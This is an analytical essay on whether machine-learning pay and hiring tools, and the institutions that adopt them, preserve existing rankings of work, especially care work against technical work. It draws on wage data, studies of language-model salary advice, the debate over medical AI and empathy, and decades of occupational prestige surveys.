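# Whether machine-learning systems reproduce existing judgements about the worth of skills and work

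## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People reward some kinds of work with more pay and respect than others, and this ranking changes slowly. Machine-learning systems find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. Employers, hospitals and public agencies now use these systems to help set pay, choose staff and organise work. Because the records reflect the existing ranking, the systems may reproduce it, and so may the institutions that use them.

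An employer might train a model on past pay and use it to estimate what a nurse and a network technician should earn. The official US pay survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), puts mean annual pay in May 2025 at $101,420 for registered nurses and $81,870 for computer network support specialists. A model that fitted these data well would put the nurse almost $20,000 ahead. Whether technical work pays more than care work (paid or unpaid work of looking after people) depends a good deal on which jobs are compared. Network and computer systems administrators earned $103,680, slightly more than the nurses, and preschool teachers earned $43,030.

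The nurse's higher pay also does not show that American employers value nursing properly. Nurses typically enter the job with a bachelor's degree, while network support specialists typically need only an associate's degree. Some of the $20,000 difference presumably reflects the nurses' longer training. Pay tables do not show whether $20,000 is too little or too much for the difference between the jobs. The employer asked what the two workers should earn, but the model can only estimate what people with those job titles did earn.

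### Two routes

The claim is that machine learning tends to preserve existing judgements about the worth of skills and work, including judgements that people might reject if they examined them carefully. This could happen in two ways that have little technical connection.

One way a machine-learning system can reproduce existing judgements is by learning a ranking of skills from its training data and repeating it in its outputs. The pay model above is an example.

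The other route is through the institution that uses the system. Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts clinical notes and saves each doctor half an hour a day. Managers decide whether to leave that time for conversation with patients or book more appointments. Those who already value throughput will probably book the appointments, as the philosopher Hatherley (2023) argues about medicine in *Data over dialogue*. The old ranking of work then survives even if the model is perfectly accurate and its data contain no such ranking, so better training data would not remove it.

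The routes can also combine to form a feedback loop. If employers use a model's estimates to set wages, those wages become part of the record on which developers train the next model.

### How a model picks up a ranking

The most common way to train a model starts from labelled examples. Each example pairs some inputs (a job title, a city, a list of required skills) with a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as a salary. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, which it uses to make a prediction. The training procedure measures how far the prediction is from the label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can predict a salary for a job that was not in the examples. The procedure measures only how close the predictions are to the labels and does not check whether the labels were fair.

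The philosopher Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, connects this with the problem of induction. Any inference from known cases to new ones needs some assumption that the evidence doesn't supply, and the most basic is that the future will resemble the past. Where injustice shaped the past, she notes, that assumption is enough to produce predictions that reflect the injustice, even if nobody deliberately adds a prejudice.

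In *When using AI to predict pay, context matters*, Decker and Hanowell, who work for the research arm of the payroll company ADP, give a partly joking demonstration of a model they built to predict pay from job titles alone. The model, which isn't used in any ADP product, relies only on the words in a title and their order, so it can estimate pay for almost any title, even an invented one. It predicts that the middle half of "professional swan fighters" would earn between $28.62 and $34.73 an hour, and the middle half of apprentice wizards between $16.36 and $21.40. These figures reflect how American employers have paid people whose titles contain similar words, although they look like valuations of the work. Decker and Hanowell make the same point seriously when they warn employers who use such tools to guide pay policy that the algorithms learn past conventions, with no information about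 whether those conventions are ethical now.

Developers often have no labels for what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Market-oriented job skill valuation with cooperative composition neural network*, wanted to estimate the value of individual job skills. No data on the value of skills existed, but job advertisements with salaries did, so they defined a skill's value as the expected salary for a job that required only that skill. Almost no such jobs exist, so their model estimates the value of each skill in an advertisement and how much weight it carries in that job, then predicts the salary as the weighted average of those values. They trained both parts of the model together, using the error in the predicted salary. Their data were 215,308 advertisements, mostly for information-technology work,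 from a Chinese recruitment site.

One result from Sun and colleagues shows the gap between a proxy and its target. Job advertisements state how well a candidate must master each skill, and "know" is a low level. Yet asking only that the candidate "know" JavaScript, a programming language, raised the estimated value by 8%. The likely reason, they explain, is that the phrase tends to appear as an extra requirement in advertisements for better-paid jobs such as software architecture, so the estimate reflects the higher pay of those jobs. They treat this as an overestimate that affects few cases, but add that it makes sense from a market point of view. Both remarks are fair, and which matters more depends on whether the aim is to measure the skill's price or its worth. *Enhancing Job Salary Prediction with Disentangled Composition Effect Modeling* (2025) still uses this approach, with sets of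 skills as input and salary as the outcome.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach ask whether a measure captures all the relevant aspects of what it is supposed to measure. The weakest check is a "sniff test" of whether the measure looks plausible, and income would most likely pass it as a stand-in for social and economic status. Pay also passes as a stand-in for the worth of work, which is probably why people so seldom go on to the harder checks. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds that measurement errors combine with other faults in the data, such as selective records. Pay data have a large fault of this kind. The American survey leaves out the self-employed, workers in private households and unpaid family workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical note. A model fitted to the survey therefore has no pay figures to learn from for a good part of all care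 work.

Developers first train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, so the text itself supplies the labels. To do this, a model turns words into lists of numbers. A list derived from which words occur together is called a word embedding. Words that appear in similar company get similar embeddings, so one can measure whether "nurse" is closer to "skilled" or to "kind". Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas (2020), in *The presence of occupational structure in online texts*, used ready-made embeddings learned from web text to look for the social order of occupations. If writers habitually describe one job with words of esteem and another without them, the embeddings will reflect that difference, even if no writer ever ranked the two jobs.

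Developers filter web pages for "quality" before training a model on them. *AboutMe* (2024) compared the scores of several such filters with occupational prestige, which is how highly people say they regard an occupation. Five of the filters were more likely to remove pages linked to lower-prestige occupations. The relationship was small but statistically clear.

A chatbot's training text alone doesn't determine its answers, however. The initial training is followed by post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review, describes as refining a model for specific tasks. Post-training can change how a model answers a question about pay, in either direction. The only way to find out what ranking the finished system produces is to test it, usually with an audit that feeds it controlled inputs and compares the outputs.

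### Describing, endorsing and acting

People in this debate confuse describing a ranking of work with endorsing it or acting on it. Saying that American preschool teachers earn less than half of what nurses earn describes a ranking. Saying that this is about what preschool teachers are worth endorses it, and offering the next preschool teacher the usual wage acts on it. The description is true, and anyone who thinks the wage unjust needs it as evidence, so a model is not at fault just for reporting low pay for childcare.

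Problems arise when a description is used to answer a question about what ought to be. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) reports experimental evidence that the two kinds of answer differ. The researchers wrote simple rules, such as a building's code for which dogs may live there. One group of people said only whether certain features were present (is the dog large?), and the researchers then applied the rule themselves. Another group saw the rule and judged directly whether the dog broke it. The experiment covered four settings, each with 2,000 images or comments, and twenty people in each group labelled every item. People who judged directly found fewer violations. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels found more violations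 than human judges did.

The study concerns rule-breaking, so it is not direct evidence about the worth of work. But a salary record is clearly a factual label, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt that training a model on facts and then applying a simple rule ("pay what is usual") would produce the judgement people would have made if asked.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a model which generates moral judgements cannot merely describe what people think, because it also creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. The paper was responding to Delphi, a model that outputs moral verdicts and that its makers presented as a purely descriptive summary of people's views. The argument seems right about Delphi, whose output has the form of a verdict, but less convincing about a table of salaries labelled "past salaries". With pay models, both the form of the output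 and how the reader uses it matter. An employer who pastes a model's estimate into an offer letter has acted on its ranking, even if no person or machine has endorsed that ranking.

### The worth of work and the treatment of workers

Much of the research on gender and AI examines a different question, whether a system treats individual men and women alike. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked language models for advice on salary negotiations, keeping the job and qualifications the same and changing only the candidate's gender. All four models in their main test recommended higher salaries for men. This finding is about how the models treat individuals. Because the study deliberately held the occupation fixed, it can't show how the models rank one occupation against another.

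A system could pass that test and still reproduce an old ranking of jobs. For example, a system that recommends a salary of $43,030 to every preschool teacher, male or female, treats individuals equally, but if childcare is underpaid, its recommendation is too low for all of them. Ibec, the Irish employers' body, makes a related complaint about European equal-pay law. It argues that much of the pay gap comes from women working in lower-paid sectors such as care and education, and that equal-pay rules do little to change this. The devaluation thesis connects the two questions. It holds that work earns less pay or esteem because women do it or because people see it as feminine. If the thesis is true, unequal treatment of women in general has lowered the pay for certain jobs, and an audit that only swaps names will miss it.

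### What would count for and against

Agreement between a model and the old ranking proves little by itself. Surgeons earn more than hospital porters, and on most views of worth they should, so a model that ranks them in that order could be following either the old ranking or a sound standard. The informative cases are those where the old ranking and a stated standard of worth disagree. Outputs that match the old ranking in these cases support the claim, while outputs that match the standard, or depart from the ranking in some other direction, count against it. Cases where the ranking has changed since the model's training data ended are also useful, because outputs that still match the old ranking almost certainly come from it.

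A model may also exaggerate a pay premium rather than just copy it, which would support a stronger form of the claim. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) compared American jobs in artificial intelligence with closely matched jobs outside it and found that the AI jobs paid 2.7% more. When the researchers changed only the job title given to language models, the AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%.

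In the same study, AI also appeared in three quarters of the models' lists of recommended investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Trabelsi and colleagues call this "prominence" rather than bias, since nobody can say how often AI ought to appear. For salaries, they could compare the models' answers with official wage data. Those data can show that a premium is exaggerated, but not that it is unjust, because they only record what people are already paid.

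Testing the institutional route means looking at where organisations put time, staff and money after they adopt the software. They should preferably be compared with similar organisations that didn't adopt it, since an institution that keeps its priorities might have kept them anyway. If care gains time or pay relative to technical work, that is evidence against the claim for this route, but the evidence is weaker if the change has an unrelated cause, such as a shortage of nurses.

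Testing the claim requires a standard of worth, and people disagree about which one to use. One view is that market price is the only worth a pay system can measure. Sun and colleagues' definition comes close to this view. Anyone who accepts it cannot test the claim, because a model that matches pay is then correct by definition. Others would ask the public, but that gives at least two answers, because a job's occupational prestige can differ from its social value (how useful to society people say it is).

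European law takes a third approach, the principle of comparable worth, which holds that different jobs of equal value should earn equal pay. According to In Principle's legal commentary *Pay Transparency Directive*, the directive, which member states had to write into national law by 7 June 2026, bases value on skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and where relevant on other factors, soft skills in particular. Scoring jobs on such factors to set pay is called job evaluation. The mention of soft skills matters for care work because older schemes could leave them out. But each country may choose its own method, as the National Law Review points out, and the method can decide the result. In an invented example, a nursing job gets 6 for skill and 9 for effort, and a network job gets 8 and 6. With equal weights, the nursing job scores higher, by 15 to 14. If skill counts double,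 the network job scores higher, by 22 to 21. The list of factors does not determine the weights, and an employer who takes them from existing pay builds the old ranking into the standard.

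## The argument over whether medical AI will raise the worth of caring skills

In *Deep Medicine* (2019), the American cardiologist Eric Topol predicted that AI would change which skills medicine values most. Medical schools and hospitals have long prized brilliant diagnosis over empathy. Topol expects machines to overtake doctors at diagnosis and other clinical tasks, so that doctors can no longer compete on medical knowledge. To stay employable, they would have to get better at what machines can't do, which he thinks is mainly empathy and care. This would put a new premium on "doctors who have the highest level of emotional intelligence" (quoted in Hatherley).

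This is an argument from scarcity. If every clinic can get an expert diagnosis from software, diagnosing well no longer sets doctors apart, and employers compete for skills that are still rare. Topol separately predicts that software will take over notes and paperwork, and that doctors will spend the freed hours with their patients. Either prediction could come true without the other. A hospital might give its doctors longer appointments and still promote the best diagnosticians. A medical school might select students for empathy and then send them to clinics where, on Topol's figures, the average American visit for an established patient lasts seven minutes.

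A scarce skill earns more only if somebody wants to pay for it. Kerasidou (2020), in *Empathy, compassion and trust balancing artificial intelligence in health care*, points out that the hopeful view depends on people continuing to value empathy highly, when patients and health systems might care more about accuracy and efficiency. It also depends on empathy staying scarce. Kerasidou mentions research on building empathetic machines, and Hatherley cites studies in which people preferred to discuss sensitive information with a computer. Topol answers that a robot can only simulate care. That may be true, but a simulation that patients accept would still compete with human care.

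### Hatherley's reply

Hatherley expects doctors and hospitals to respond to the same machines by carrying on with their existing priorities. The argument has five premises:

1. As machines overtake them at diagnosis, doctors will mostly retrain for other technical work that people still do better.
2. Even if doctors did become expert carers, hospitals would cut staff before hiring them, because cutting staff improves measured efficiency.
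3. Western culture regards caring skills as feminine and ranks them below technical skills, which it regards as masculine.
4. Machine-learning systems mostly reinforce that ranking.
5. Institutions, habits and traditions hold social values in place, so a new technology cannot shift them by itself.

Hatherley concludes that medical AI is unlikely to raise the worth of caring skills. Only the fourth of Hatherley's five premises is about the models themselves, so the argument depends mainly on claims about institutions.

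### What doctors would do

Hatherley's best evidence that doctors will choose technical work is a 2016 proposal by Jha and Topol that radiologists and pathologists become "information specialists". These specialists would interpret the important data, advise on whether a further test is worth doing and combine the results for other clinicians. These duties are technical, as Hatherley observes, and it is awkward for Topol to have recommended them. But radiologists and pathologists mostly work with images and samples, so the proposal is a poor guide to what a family doctor or a psychiatrist would do.

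The other evidence dates from 1970, when William Schwartz wrote that students and physicians who saw early diagnostic programs were commonly anxious about surrendering memory and analysis to a machine. He doubted that most physicians had the temperament or training to turn gracefully to the emotional side of illness. But medical schools had presumably chosen and trained those physicians for analysis, and Topol expects schools to start choosing students differently. A reluctant generation of physicians would delay the shift to emotional care but not necessarily prevent it.

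Hatherley's premise also requires plenty of technical work that people still do better than machines. The more fully Topol's technical forecast comes true, the less of that work there will be for doctors to retrain in.

But if Hatherley is right that few doctors will take up caring, then by Topol's reasoning those who do should be worth more, because they are rarer. Doctors' reluctance would defeat the prediction only if hospitals also had little wish to hire good carers, so the argument depends mostly on what hospitals will pay for.

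### What hospitals would pay for

Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, argue that Topol describes what AI makes possible but neglects the economics that will decide how hospitals use it. They expect for-profit providers to use any saved time to see more patients. Public hospitals will probably do the same, partly to save money and partly because treating more people is fairer when access is limited. They add that organisations fixate on what they can measure, and that minutes per patient are easier to measure than care, which is subtle.

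A manager who values care highly may still book more appointments, out of fairness to people on the waiting list who are getting no care at all. More patients per day would show that Topol's prediction about time had failed, but would not by itself show that the hospital places a low value on care. Whether software for clinical notes saves any time is a separate question.

The further claim that hospitals will shed staff before they hire carers is an inference from incentives, and Hatherley gives no example of a hospital that did so. Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, a 2026 news article, describes a study in which firms that adopted AI employed more people overall, hiring more senior staff at the expense of juniors. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025)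 summarises an analysis by Bouke Klein Teeselink in which high-paying firms and professional occupations had the largest falls in employment and wages, while AI left lower-paid sectors largely unaffected. Neither is a study of hospitals, so they don't settle what hospitals will do.

Klein Teeselink's result suggests a possibility that neither Topol nor Hatherley discusses. If AI pushes down the pay of technical professionals, the pay gap between them and carers narrows even if no employer pays carers more and no one changes their mind about the worth of care.

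Hatherley's own review of the benefits of empathy also gives hospitals a financial reason to want it. Patients of caring clinicians are more satisfied, more likely to follow their treatment and less likely to sue. Lawsuits are also easier to count than compassion. The drive for efficiency that Hatherley describes could favour hiring good carers if the hospital pays for lawsuits and failed treatment, but it probably won't if someone else does.

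Even then, the hospital might not hire doctors to sit with patients. Sparrow and Hatherley expect AI to help break complex medical work into smaller tasks for people with narrower skills. Once software makes the diagnosis, a manager could reasonably question paying a doctor's high salary for time spent sitting with the patient, and could give that task to a nurse or care assistant at the usual wage. Hospital staff would then spend more of their working day on empathy without earning more. Topol's prediction is about how medicine selects and trains doctors, so it could come true for them without raising other care workers' pay.

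One reply is that caring and diagnosing may be hard to separate. Sparrow and Hatherley note that patients often bring up what is really worrying them while a doctor is taking their history or examining them. Kerasidou adds that patients trust doctors for both their skill and their goodwill, and asks whether goodwill would be enough if machines supplied the skill. If it wouldn't be, handing diagnosis to software would make doctors less effective as carers just when Topol expects them to specialise in caring.

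### Caring skills as women's skills

Hatherley's premise about gender draws on the philosopher Rosemarie Tong, who wrote in 1997 that schools can teach empathy as a skill and care as a virtue. Tong argued that the medical profession would not teach them wholeheartedly until men and women shared caregiving equally and society valued the skills and virtues its culture associates with women as much as those it associates with men. Topol expects a change in technology to make medicine start prizing empathy. If Tong is right, a much larger social change has to come first, and Hatherley thinks installing software in hospitals is extremely unlikely to bring that about.

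The history Hatherley collects fits this view. In 1927 the physician Francis Peabody reported complaints that young graduates were too "scientific" and did not know how to take care of patients. In the 1960s the profession's ideal attitude was "detached concern". More recent studies have found that medical students' empathy declines during their education.

But the same history also fits an explanation unrelated to gender. Kerasidou blames the recent neglect of empathy on an ageing population and on the austerity that followed the 2008 financial crisis in Europe. Robert Francis, who chaired the inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, described huge pressure there to balance the books. Research in English emergency departments in 2017 found that pressure to meet targets left doctors and nurses less able to practise empathetic care. If budgets and targets are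 the cause of the neglect, a government could change them without waiting for gender equality.

Both explanations may be partly true, since managers under pressure might find care easy to cut because they already think of it as soft. Separating them would require comparing caring jobs that mostly women do with similar jobs that mostly men do, under the same budget. Tong's "until" implies that nothing short of the two social changes would be enough, but neither Peabody's complaint nor the decline in students' empathy shows that.

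Hatherley supports the premise that machine learning reinforces the gendered ranking with six citations and no further argument. One citation is to *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a pilot study of the shortage of women and minorities in the AI industry, based on a review of existing research. West and colleagues report that women received only 18% of author credits on papers at leading AI conferences and held 15% of AI research posts at Facebook and 10% at Google.

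The AI Now Institute's report links this to bias in the technology itself and also covers AI systems that reflect and amplify stereotypes.

This evidence concerns who builds AI and how its products portray people. It is more relevant to the treatment of women than to the worth of their work, and it doesn't show that machine learning reinforces the ranking of diagnosis above empathy. Experiments that have models rate jobs address that question more directly. The weak support for this premise matters less here because Hatherley's conclusion about hospitals doesn't depend on it.

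### How slowly values change

The claim that society holds its values firmly in place comes from conservation research, not from work on medicine or gender. In their essay *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation*, Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues (2017) reviewed theory and earlier case studies to assess whether conservationists could persuade whole societies to care more about nature. They conclude that values are usually stable across generations and that deliberate campaigns to shift them are unlikely to work. For example, Americans put more emphasis on social order after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but four years later they had returned to their earlier priorities.

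Manfredo and colleagues use "values" to mean very broad goals that guide people across many situations, such as security, achievement or mastery over nature. A hospital's preference for diagnostic skill over empathy is much narrower and looks more like what they call an attitude or a norm. They recommend that conservationists work on attitudes, norms and behaviour because those are easier to change than values. Their evidence that broad values are stable may therefore not apply to the ranking of medical skills.

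They also say that values do shift when the way people live changes greatly. One of their examples is farming in China, where people in rice-growing regions, who have to cooperate closely to raise a crop, value interdependence more than people in wheat-growing regions do. Another is the American West, where settlers facing harsh conditions adopted new technologies and social arrangements and came to prize independence. If ways of earning a living shape values this much, a technology that transformed doctors' daily work might eventually do so too.

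Two other conservation researchers, Ives and Fischer, dispute the essay's conclusion in *The self-sabotage of conservation*. They accept that values are hard to change but deny that this is a reason to stop trying. They point to votes for women and to the decline of racial discrimination over fifty years as changes that people had to seek. Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues reply in *Revisiting the challenge of intentional value shift* that Ives and Fischer offer little research to support their hopes. Manfredo's group thinks that people first adopt new behaviour because it has become advantageous and routine, and that new values follow.

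That order fits Topol's argument better than Hatherley's use of the essay suggests, because Topol also expects work to change first and esteem to follow. But caring must first become advantageous, and for a hospital doctor that depends largely on what the hospital rewards. The evidence about values therefore raises the economic question again.

The timescale of Topol's prediction also matters, because a slow change in values is compatible with a slow version of it. Topol is writing about the next several decades, and Manfredo and colleagues say that detecting even a rapid shift in values would take decades of observation. Surveys and pay records could show how stable people's rankings of work have been.

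### Whether doctors could force the change

Slowness supports the conclusion that technology alone will not raise the worth of caring skills. Hatherley's stronger conclusion, that medical AI is unlikely to do so, also depends on the claim that nothing else will bring about the change. Activism might. Topol concedes that hospitals could use the efficiency gains to demand more of clinicians, and says that giving the saved time to patients "will require human activism, especially among clinicians".

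Sparrow and Hatherley call this a hope rather than a prediction, and probably a naive one. Successful political action usually needs a confident group with a shared identity. They expect AI to make doctors less confident by making redundant the skills that many have built their professional identity on. They also expect it to shift authority towards the people who manage and design computer systems. Hospitals may also use AI to monitor doctors' performance. On this account, AI would weaken the profession just when Topol needs it to take political action.

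They add that American doctors have failed at this before. Doctors did not win universal health care, stop the rise of managed care (in which insurers control costs by restricting treatment) in the 1990s, or resist the damaging introduction of electronic records in the 2000s. Topol himself says doctors allowed "grossly inadequate" electronic records into the clinic.

Electronic records are the strongest of these cases because they also involve software that hospitals bought and doctors had to use. Universal health care is a weaker case. It counts as a defeat for doctors' activism only if doctors as a group fought for it, which Sparrow and Hatherley don't show. All three cases are American, and doctors who negotiate with a single public employer might fare differently. These cases give good reason to doubt that doctors will win, but not to conclude that they will lose everywhere over several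 decades.

Sparrow and Hatherley close with the more careful claim that the decline in human contact has economic, and therefore political, causes, and that it is naive to expect technological change alone to reverse it. The evidence supports this claim well. It gives some support to Hatherley's judgement of "unlikely" where hospitals keep their present incentives, but much less where a government or insurer changes them.

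### The same argument for the whole labour market

In *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 report from King's College London, Seo and Chung extend this kind of argument well beyond medicine. They argue that AI is entering a labour market already divided by gender and will probably deepen its inequalities unless someone intervenes. They describe two mechanisms. One is a feedback loop of gender bias in models and their training data. The other is that women do more unpaid care, which lowers the standing of "women's work" in general and leaves women less time to learn new skills.

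Much of their framework concerns how individual women are treated. They cite a study in which British evaluators who saw identical CVs prepared with AI were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. The part closest to Hatherley concerns occupations. Seo and Chung argue that existing values influence which jobs people think a machine could do and which they think worth automating. People tend to regard "supporting" work as easy to replace, while unpaid care attracts too little investment for anyone to build useful tools for it. Where employers do automate care, misconceptions about the expertise it requires can lower its standing further.

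Seo and Chung treat too little automation as a sign that society undervalues care, and automation as a cause of further devaluation. Both may be true of different jobs, but together they leave few outcomes that would count against their prediction. Pay offers a better test. If employers introduced AI into care work and pay for that work then rose relative to similar jobs without AI, that would be evidence against the theory. Seo and Chung seem to regard the matter as open, since they want policymakers to ask whether automation lowers the pay and status of care work.

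They incorrectly attribute to the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, a prediction that jobs done mostly by women are twice as likely to be "replaced". According to Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*, the agency's finding is about exposure to generative AI, which could affect 29% of female-dominated occupations and 16% of male-dominated ones. An exposed job is one whose tasks AI could change, for better or worse. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, likewise finds that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to language models, but that male-dominated ones are more exposed to AI in general.

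Employment figures suggest that exposure to AI has been worse for women with less education than for women with degrees. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reports estimates comparing 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. Among people with no more than a high-school education, a one-point rise in a job's AI exposure went with an 8.8% rise in employment for men and a 9.5% fall for women. Among people with at least a four-year degree, the figures were 0.8% for men and 0.7% for women. These estimates measure only employment, and a job can lose workers without losing pay or respect.

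Seo and Chung, like Sparrow and Hatherley, do not claim that the outcome is fixed. They write that technology "is not deterministic" because people decide what is worth building and whose work is worth preserving.

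## How stable rankings of work have been, from surveys, pay records and old texts

In 1947 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked a national sample of Americans to judge the "general standing" of a list of jobs, from excellent to poor. NORC ran similar surveys in 1963–65, 1989 and 2012, and Americans ranked the jobs in nearly the same order each time. According to Keiko Nakao's encyclopedia entry *Occupational Prestige*, Hodge, Siegel and Rossi (1964) found a correlation of 0.99 between the 1947 ratings and their own, and Nakao and Treas (1994) found one of 0.96 between the mid-1960s and 1989. With a correlation of 1, a job's score in one survey would exactly predict its score in the other.

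The three later surveys are easy to compare because they used the same task. Nakao and Treas write in *Computing 1989 Occupational Prestige Scores* that they mainly aimed to replicate the 1960s study. Smith and Son (2014) describe the latest round in *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey*. Interviewers asked each person to sort 90 cards with job titles into a ladder of nine boxes, from the lowest possible social standing at the bottom to the highest at the top. In total, 1,001 people rated 860 titles. Everyone received the same 20 core titles, and about 80 people rated each of the others.

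The 20 core titles also appear in the 1960s results, and their scores correlate at about 0.96 across those 48 years. The 20 include no nurses, childcare workers or elder-care workers, so little can be inferred from this about care work. *Changing Work, Unchanged Status*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares the 1989 and 2012 surveys and finds that the hierarchy stayed largely stable.

Different countries also rank occupations similarly. In 1977 the sociologist Donald Treiman collected 85 prestige studies from 60 societies. American ratings correlated with those of the other 59 at 0.84 on average, from 0.98 for Canada down to 0.54 for Zaire. Sociologists now call this supposed sameness across time and place the "Treiman constant", and some rely on it heavily. Krueger (2026), in a study of how Germans rate their own jobs, notes that the German scores on Treiman's scale still come mainly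 from surveys of the 1950s to 1970s. Researchers who keep using old scores because they assume rankings are stable cannot detect later changes from those scores.

Prestige rankings are stable partly because prestige follows pay and education, and the relative pay and education of different jobs also change slowly. Nakao reports that these two factors account for about 80% of the variation in prestige between occupations. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, found that pay and education carried about equal weight in 2012, whereas education had counted for more in the 1960s and in 1989. Because people seem to look partly at pay when they rank a job, prestige surveys are a poor independent check on whether pay is right.

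### How a high correlation hides movement

A correlation describes the whole list of jobs, from janitors to surgeons. The differences across that list are so large that a single job can move a long way with little effect on the correlation. The table shows scores for some American jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two columns come from Nakao. The third converts the average ratings in Smith and Son using the standard formula from Hout and colleagues, 12.5 × (rating − 1).

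| Job title | 1964 | 1989 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer | 76 | 75 | 68 |
| Banker | 72 | 63 | 64 |
| Medical technician | 61 | 68 | 59 |
| Bank teller | 50 | 43 | 40 |
| Policeman | 48 | 59 | 63 |
| Housekeeper in a private home | 25 | 34 | 31 |
| Janitor | 16 | 22 | 25 |

In 1964 Americans rated bank tellers slightly above policemen. By 2012 policemen were more than 20 points ahead and had almost caught up with bankers.

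Changes of this size can occur even with a correlation of 0.96. For the 160 titles that appeared in both the 1964 and 1989 surveys, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the 1989 scores was 15.8 points. With a correlation of 0.96, a job's 1989 score typically differed from the score predicted from its 1964 score by 15.8 × √(1 − 0.96²), or about 4.4 points. Policemen and bank tellers were both about 9 points from their predicted scores, in opposite directions.

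When a small group of jobs moves together, the overall correlation can change even less. Suppose five care jobs in the middle of those 160 titles had each gained 15 points, the gap in 1989 between a welder and a construction superintendent, and nothing else had changed. The correlation would still have been about 0.99. To find out whether the standing of care had changed, a researcher would have to look at the care jobs themselves.

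Correlations also don't measure changes that widen or narrow all the gaps between jobs by the same proportion. If every score moved halfway towards the average, the gap between surgeons and janitors would halve, but the correlation between the old and new scores would be 1. Something like this happened on a small scale between 1964 and 1989, when low-status service and farming jobs gained prestige and the spread of scores narrowed from 17.3 to 15.8.

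### Where care work stands

Spanish surveys show far more movement than American ones. In *Is the “Treiman constant” actually constant?*, Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga compared ratings from 1991 and 2013. The rank correlation was 0.73 across 66 broad groups of occupations and 0.56 across 207 narrower ones. Care assistants in nursing rose from 133rd place to 32nd, and other personal care assistants from 190th to 79th. Legislators and senior officials fell from 5th place to last.

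The second survey took place during a deep slump, when unemployment reached 26% and many Spaniards blamed politicians and bankers. That probably explains why legislators fell in the ranking better than it explains why care assistants rose. Some of the changes in rank may also be noise, partly because Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga had to convert the two surveys to a common list of occupations. Ships' deck crews, a tiny occupation, rose 124 places, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in public opinion. The result for care is more convincing because two large, neighbouring occupational groups rose by similar amounts.

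The ranking of Spanish occupations by wage, meanwhile, remained very stable. Esteem for care assistants seems to have risen sharply without a general reordering of pay, and long before anyone used generative AI. The wage comparison covers only broad groups, so care assistants in particular may still have had a pay rise.

In the United States, the 2012 ratings put some care jobs level with or above technical ones. Registered nurses averaged 6.5 on the nine-box ladder, compared with 5.8 for network administrators. Home-care aides for the elderly averaged 5.1, about the same as network support technicians at 5.0. Day-care aides ranked lower, at 3.6, the same as waiters and well below computer helpdesk technicians at 4.7.

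Nursery school teachers had a prestige rating of 5.3, slightly higher than network support technicians. But in the official pay figures for May 2025, preschool teachers earned little more than half as much as network support specialists. The ratings and pay figures are 13 years apart and the job titles don't match perfectly, but the pay gap is very large. A model trained on prestige ratings would probably rank these two jobs in the opposite order from one trained on wages, so "the existing ranking" of work depends on which record is used.

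*Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024) presents newer ratings of 576 job titles by 2,429 people, in which prestige and usefulness to society were correlated but distinct. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) report in *A Technological Construction of Society* that scores from the language model GPT-4 correlate highly with these British ratings.

The surveys give little evidence that people look down on a job because women do it. Hout and colleagues found that the share of women in an occupation had no significant effect on its 2012 rating after they accounted for pay and education, and most of the older American studies that Nakao reviews found little or no effect. European results conflict. Krueger cites German and Spanish studies in which mostly male and mostly female occupations had more prestige than mixed ones, and Swedish and Spanish studies that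 found the reverse. In Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga's figures, the most female-dominated occupations had lower prestige than comparable mixed ones in 1991 and higher prestige in 2013.

Many of these comparisons hold pay constant, but the devaluation of women's work might operate mainly through wages. If a job pays less because women do it, and people then respect it less because it pays less, adjusting for pay removes that effect.

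### The pay penalty for caring

The sociologists Paula England and Michelle Budig and the economist Nancy Folbre published the best-known study of care wages in 2002. *Wages of Virtue*, the 2001 working-paper version, defines care work as a face-to-face service that develops the recipient's health, skills or other capabilities. This broad definition includes teachers, doctors, librarians and clergy as well as nurses and childcare workers.

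England and colleagues followed 10,670 young Americans from 1982 to 1993 and compared people's wages in care jobs with the same people's wages in other jobs. Simply comparing carers with other workers would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in ability or ambition. The statistical model gives each person a constant, which absorbs anything about that person that affects pay and doesn't change over time. It also adjusts for education, experience, part-time hours, union contracts, physical hazards, the cognitive demands of the job and the share of women in it.

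*Who Cares* (Hirsch and Manzella, 2014) summarises findings that care work paid 5% less for women and 6% less for men. These averages cover very different jobs. Female childcare workers faced large penalties, but the group containing nurses, therapists and medical assistants earned a premium of 8% for women and 4% for men. Doctors appeared to face a penalty of 10% for women and 17% for men, almost certainly because nobody in the sample was older than about 35, so the doctors had only just started their careers.

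The nurses' premium makes it harder to argue from these data that hospitals underpay caring. It fits the narrower claim that care pays badly where it doesn't require a recognised medical qualification.

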